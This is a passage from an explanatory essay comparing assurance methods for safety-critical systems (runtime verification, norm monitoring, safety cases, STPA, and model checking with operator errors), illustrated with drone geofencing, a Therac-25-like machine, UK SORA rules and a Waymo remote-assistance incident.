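The monitor gives a final verdict only when no later event could change it. Until then, the verdict is inconclusive, because the crew might still get authorisation or launch without it.

The formula is easy to get wrong. If an officer authorises a mission and then withdraws the authorisation, this machine stays in the authorised state and accepts the flight. It would also accept every later mission after a single authorisation. The unit needs a separate monitor for each mission and a formula that allows for withdrawal.

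For some formulas, a monitor can reach only one of the two verdicts, true or false. "The drone is always inside its area" becomes false as soon as the drone leaves, but it can't become true while the drone might still leave. "The drone eventually returns to base" can become true but never false, because the drone might still return later. Adding a deadline makes a false verdict possible. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives an example that can get neither verdict, in which a drone arrives at its destination and leaves it infinitely often. For properties that leave ordinary monitors inconclusive forever, *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) proposes a monitor that makes a prediction and gives a confidence score. The prediction eventually becomes correct, and confidence in it then keeps rising.

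### Safety cases and STPA

A safety case brings together evidence from several methods. It starts with a claim, such as "the risk of the drone leaving its area is acceptable", and an argument that divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For the drone, these might be:

- The software turns the drone back before it reaches the boundary. The evidence is a proof and a series of flight tests.
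- The position data are accurate to within 10 metres. The evidence is sensor tests and maintenance records.
- The crew loads the current boundary before every flight. The evidence is a written procedure and training records.

The argument depends on its assumptions. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes safety performance indicators, measurements that engineers attach to claims to check whether the assumptions hold. For example, if training records show that crews have learned to load the current boundary file, the share of flights with an outdated file would show whether they do it.

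The engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) partly for accidents in which every component works as designed but the components interact badly. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with commands in one direction and feedback in the other. People and organisations appear as controllers alongside the software.
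3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for the wrong length of time.
4. Look for reasons why a controller might do any of these things.

For example, an officer could authorise a mission before the forecast arrives, or fail to withdraw the authorisation when a storm develops. An operator could launch without authorisation because the screen still shows "approved" from the previous mission. The analysts might then require the screen to show a mission number next to every approval. They have found a way the norm could be broken, but haven't checked whether any crew has broken it.

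According to Wang and Pinto, safety analyses traditionally considered the operator only as someone who could reduce a hazard, although operators fail too.

| Method | What a good result supports | What it covers | Access needed | When it applies | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The system worked in the conditions tried | A machine, or people and machines together | A working system or simulator | Mostly before use | The tests leave out the conditions that cause trouble |
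| Model checking | Every run of the model has the property | Whatever the model includes | An accurate model | Before use | The model is wrong or too large to search |
| Runtime verification | This run satisfied the property | Anything that produces observable events | Events only | During or after use | Events are missing or false, or the verdict stays inconclusive |
| Safety case | The risk is acceptable under stated assumptions | Potentially the whole system, including people | Designs, test results and operating records | Before use, with later updates | An assumption is false, or the argument ignores contrary evidence |
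| STPA | Analysts have found ways that control could become unsafe | Machines, people and organisations | Knowledge of who controls what | From early design onwards | Analysts overlook a controller or a scenario |
| Normative monitoring | This behaviour followed the norm | Machines, people and procedures as carried out | Records of behaviour | During or after use | The norm is poor, or records are missing or false |

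### Keeping the drone inside its area

Suppose a drone flies at up to 20 metres per second. Its geofence software checks the position once a second, turning back takes four seconds, and the measured position may be wrong by 10 metres. The drone could travel 100 metres in those five seconds, so the software has to start the turn at least 110 metres from the boundary.

A formal proof can establish that the software orders the drone to turn whenever the measured distance to the edge of its area falls below 110 metres. But if a tailwind pushes the drone to 30 metres per second, it could travel 150 metres before turning. Because the measurement can be off by 10 metres, the drone could end up 50 metres outside its area. The proof would still be correct, because it covers the software's order and not the wind.

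A flight test could expose the problem, but only if someone tested the drone in a wind that strong.

An on-board monitor could measure the actual speed and turn the drone back sooner. It has to apply a stricter rule that keeps the drone some distance inside the boundary, because by the time the verdict is "false", the drone is already outside. The monitor may therefore turn back a drone that would never have left.

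Checking a drone's route after landing is too late to prevent a violation, but an evaluator can then confirm that the drone stayed inside its area for the whole flight, which was impossible while it was still flying. The evaluator can also compare the route with the boundary in the mission order. This could reveal, for example, that the crew loaded last week's boundary, in which case the geofence software and the on-board monitor would both work correctly but keep the drone inside the wrong area.

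### Flying only with authorisation

None of those four checks can detect an unauthorised flight, because none of them uses any record of the authorisation.

Assurance methods can still deal with this norm if engineers apply them to a lock on the drone. Engineers could prove that the lock opens only for a valid code. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), an automated vehicle similarly waits for a remote operator to authorise the start of the drive. The small car model in *PAT-Agent* includes a comparable property, that nobody can drive without a licensed driver.

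| Type of check | "The drone stays within its area" | "No flight without authorisation" |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The geofence software orders a turn at the set distance | The launch lock opens only for a valid code |
| Test | The drone turned back in the conditions flown | The lock refused expired codes and codes for other missions |
| Monitor during the mission | Software turns the drone back | Software compares the launch request with the planning file and alerts someone |
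| Check afterwards | An evaluator compares the route with the mission order | An evaluator compares the launch time with the authorisation |

Engineers could also apply model checking to the procedure, much as Verdiesen proposes for the planning net, but this would not show whether a crew followed the procedure.

A valid code doesn't show that the officer who issued it had read the plan or had the authority to issue it, but an evaluator can check the officer's authority against the duty roster.

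### Whether the two kinds of monitoring really differ

Runtime verification and norm monitoring overlap heavily, since both compare a trace with a formal rule and give a verdict. Bulling and colleagues write norms in the same temporal logic that engineers use for software. In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues represent each norm as a transition network, which works much like the three-state machine above. Aler Tubella and colleagues list formal verification and simulation, alongside monitoring, as ways to carry out the observation stage of the Glass Box.

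Normative monitoring and technical assurance may differ in where their rules come from. Norms come from institutions or communities, whereas software requirements come from engineers. The source affects who can change a rule more than how the rule is formalized. If an aviation authority orders a drone to stay in its area and an engineer copies the order into a specification, the norm and the requirement have the same formula, but the engineer can't drop the order as they could an unnecessary software requirement.

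The parties to a norm may also have reasons to dispute the evidence. In an example from Modgil and colleagues, a purchaser's finance department has to pay a supplier within seven days. If the supplier's own report counts as proof of payment, the supplier can withhold the report and get the department punished. If a message from the department counts as proof, the department can send it without paying. So the parties have to agree in advance what counts as payment and whom they trust to observe it, because a formula containing the word "paid" doesn't settle either question.

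The inclusion of people is a weaker basis for distinguishing normative monitoring from technical assurance, because runtime verification can process a person's signature as easily as a sensor reading, and STPA treats people as controllers from the start.

A bigger practical difference between normative monitoring and technical assurance is the consequences of a verdict. A false report about an officer could end a career, while a false alarm about software may waste an engineer's afternoon. Modgil and colleagues therefore want a monitor to notify people when a norm applies to them and what sanctions they face, and to explain any violation so that the right person is held responsible. The difference is still one of degree, since many violations lead only to a conversation at the debrief.

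The usual three verdicts are also a poor fit for some norms. A driver who has to keep left can violate the norm, then return to the left and follow it again. The monitor of Modgil and colleagues would switch from "fulfilled" to "violated" and back. A monitor with final verdicts would stay at "false" after the first violation, so it couldn't distinguish a driver who drifted across the line once from one who stayed on the wrong side.

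Assurance and monitoring methods can usefully be divided into those that support predictions and those that check what happened. Tests, proofs and safety cases support conclusions about future flights, while runtime verification and normative monitoring are used to judge particular flights. In this respect, runtime verification has more in common with normative monitoring than with the other assurance methods, even though engineers developed it for software.

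### Proofs that include the operator

A proof about a machine and its operator depends on assumptions about what the operator will do. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, point out that a pilot can always crash an aircraft. If the model lets the pilot do anything the controls allow, no proof of safety is possible. They therefore model the procedure the operator should follow, then add mistakes to it.

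One example is a radiation therapy machine loosely based on the Therac-25. It treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays. The X-ray mode uses about 100 times the beam current and needs a device called a spreader in front of the beam. The machine must never fire at the X-ray current with the spreader out of place, because the dose could kill the patient.

When the operator follows the procedure, the model checker proves this property in under a second, after visiting 1,648 states. Bolton and colleagues then let the operator make one mistake anywhere in the procedure, such as omitting, repeating or inserting an action. The program now finds a way for the machine to give the dangerous dose:

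1. The patient needs the electron beam, but the operator presses "X" instead of "E". The machine sets the X-ray power level and moves the spreader into place.
2. The operator sees the wrong treatment on the screen and goes back.
3. The operator presses "E". The spreader moves away, but the power takes time to come down.
4. The operator confirms the treatment, waits until the machine shows that the beam is ready, and fires. The beam is still at the X-ray level.

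The operator pressed one wrong key, noticed and corrected the mistake, and did everything else right. The fault was in the ready signal, which didn't wait for the power to change. When Bolton and colleagues made it wait, the model checker proved the machine safe for up to four operator mistakes.

The number of states grows roughly exponentially with the number of mistakes allowed. In 2012, a small benchmark with eight mistakes and 16 possible actions used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. Exponential growth soon uses up the larger memory of today's computers too. The method also doesn't generate errors in which people act too quickly, although fast typing contributed to the Therac-25 accidents.

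Recent studies apply the same idea elsewhere. *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (2025) examines what happens when someone skips a step in an identity check or clicks on the wrong verification link. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses formal analysis to find a fault in an aircraft system, which keeps using an unreliable sensor if the pilot neither agrees nor disagrees that it is unreliable.

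Researchers can also learn the human model instead of writing it by hand. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, derive a coarse driver model from simulations, then calculate whether the automation can guarantee safety whatever the modelled driver does. Their case study, a simplified driving scenario, shows that the method can work, but it doesn't establish that real drivers would stay within the model.

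*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes models that include how likely people are to make mistakes. One is used to assess the reliability of a pharmacy's procedures, with error rates derived from experts' estimates. Others use patterns of behaviour learned from logs of users' actions. Where logs exist, they seem a better basis than experts' estimates.

These models still leave out much of what makes people unreliable. Wang and Pinto discuss workload, trust and boredom, which affect performance but are hard to define precisely or measure directly. For example, a model that allows four separate slips doesn't represent an operator who has stopped looking at the screen after an hour of boredom.

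### What each approach leaves to the other

A monitor detects a violation only once it has happened. In the original radiation machine, a monitor that compared the beam level with the spreader's position would have found the fault only when a patient received the dose, whereas the model checker found it without exposing a patient.

Detection can also take a long time. Bollig gives the example of a system in which every hidden error eventually produces a visible sign, but there is no limit on how long this takes, so an observer might find out too late.

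Following a poor norm doesn't ensure safety either, and the Glass Box's guarantee has the same weakness. If the drone unit's procedure lets crews fly in any wind, the drone can cross the boundary even when a crew follows the procedure exactly.

Assurance depends just as heavily on things it doesn't check. Suppose a safety case claims that the drone will leave its area on no more than one flight in 10,000, and engineers have proved that the geofence software is correct. If crews load an outdated boundary on one flight in 500, and one in ten of those flights strays outside the real area, the rate is

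$$\frac{1}{500} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{2}{10{,}000}$$

That is twice the limit even with no software faults, and more work on the software wouldn't reduce it. Someone has to find out how often crews load the wrong file.

As with the weekly audits, monitoring would soon reveal a common mistake but would take much longer to confirm that a mistake is rare. The limit is one flight in 1,000 with the wrong file loaded. Showing with 95% confidence that crews meet it would take about 3,000 flights in a row without a mistake, or almost six years at ten missions a week. A unit with so few flights would do better to make the software reject outdated files.

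Monitors can contain faults, so they need assurance too. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a safety monitor for people working alongside robots, with proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proofs show that the monitor follows its safety policy, prevents the robot from continuing when that would be unsafe, and intervenes no more than necessary. They can't show that the sensors supply accurate data.

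### A drone approval scheme that depends on crews

The UK's approval scheme for riskier drone flights explicitly makes safety depend on what people do. Since April 2025, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has accepted a method called UK SORA for assessing the risk of these flights, according to sUAS News' *CAA UK SORA Update* (2025). One of the method's objectives, the CAA's *OSO 8*, is that operational procedures are "defined, validated and adhered to".

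The requirements for operators depend on the risk, which the scheme grades from 1 to 6. At level 1, operators declare that they have suitable procedures, a clear assignment of tasks and a checklist, and provide evidence that the CAA may assess. From level 2, they must also use flight tests or a validated simulation to prove that their procedures for abnormal situations and emergencies are adequate. From level 3, the CAA itself assesses the evidence and "will validate continuing compliance through oversight".

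Adherence is part of the objective at every level, but an explicit commitment to check it over time appears only from level 3. Even then, the objective doesn't specify how many flights inspectors should examine or which records they should use. An inspector who reads only the manual and the flight-test results would learn that the procedures work, but not whether crews follow them on routine flights.

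According to the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, an application that uses the scheme's method "shall be assumed to meet" the target level of safety, which should be equivalent to that of manned aviation. The CAA is still working with an international group of regulators to validate some of the assumptions behind that target. If those assumptions are wrong, an operator could meet every objective and still be less safe than intended.

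*Has UK SORA Made Drone Safety Better* (2026), an opinion piece in sUAS News, complains that the new scheme replaced a consolidated safety case with "a document-tracking exercise" in which each claim needs its own evidence. It also criticises using maps and census data to estimate how many people are on the ground, because the number changes with the time of day, the season and the weather. The second criticism seems stronger. Separate evidence for each claim can make an inspector's job easier, but a census can't show how many people are in a park on a sunny afternoon. A crew could count them before take-off, and a monitor could check that the count was done.

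### When the software asks a person

Some runtime assurance schemes pass a problem to a person when the software can't solve it. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), monitors in an automated vehicle alert a control centre, and an operator there takes over control and responsibility for safety. The vehicle gets both back once the operator confirms that the problem is over. While the operator is in charge, the vehicle's safety depends on that person being alert and competent. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) says that a control centre's safety measures may include monitoring operators for fatigue and ensuring that they have the right qualifications.

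The driverless taxi company Waymo uses a weaker form of human help, in which the car stays in control but can ask a person about an unusual situation. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited this remote assistance programme and the processes behind its safety case. The auditors reviewed training and working practices, spent several days on site, and concluded that the remote assistance programme followed industry best practice.

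Two months later, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the agent wrongly answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended, but there was no crash. Waymo had already recalled its vehicles in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026).

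The auditors compared Waymo's policies and practices with an industry standard. They didn't measure how often agents answer correctly, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that the audit was mistaken. To measure accuracy, Waymo could save each question with the images the agent saw, and have a second person answer a random sample without seeing the first answer. It would need to count wrong answers about school buses separately, because these questions are among the few that matter most, and their error rate could be high even if the overall rate is low.

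Waymo says its cars don't rely solely on an agent's answer, but this car drove on after getting one. Engineers could make the car wait whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent says. They would then have to test how reliably the cameras detect stop arms, including when traffic blocks the view.
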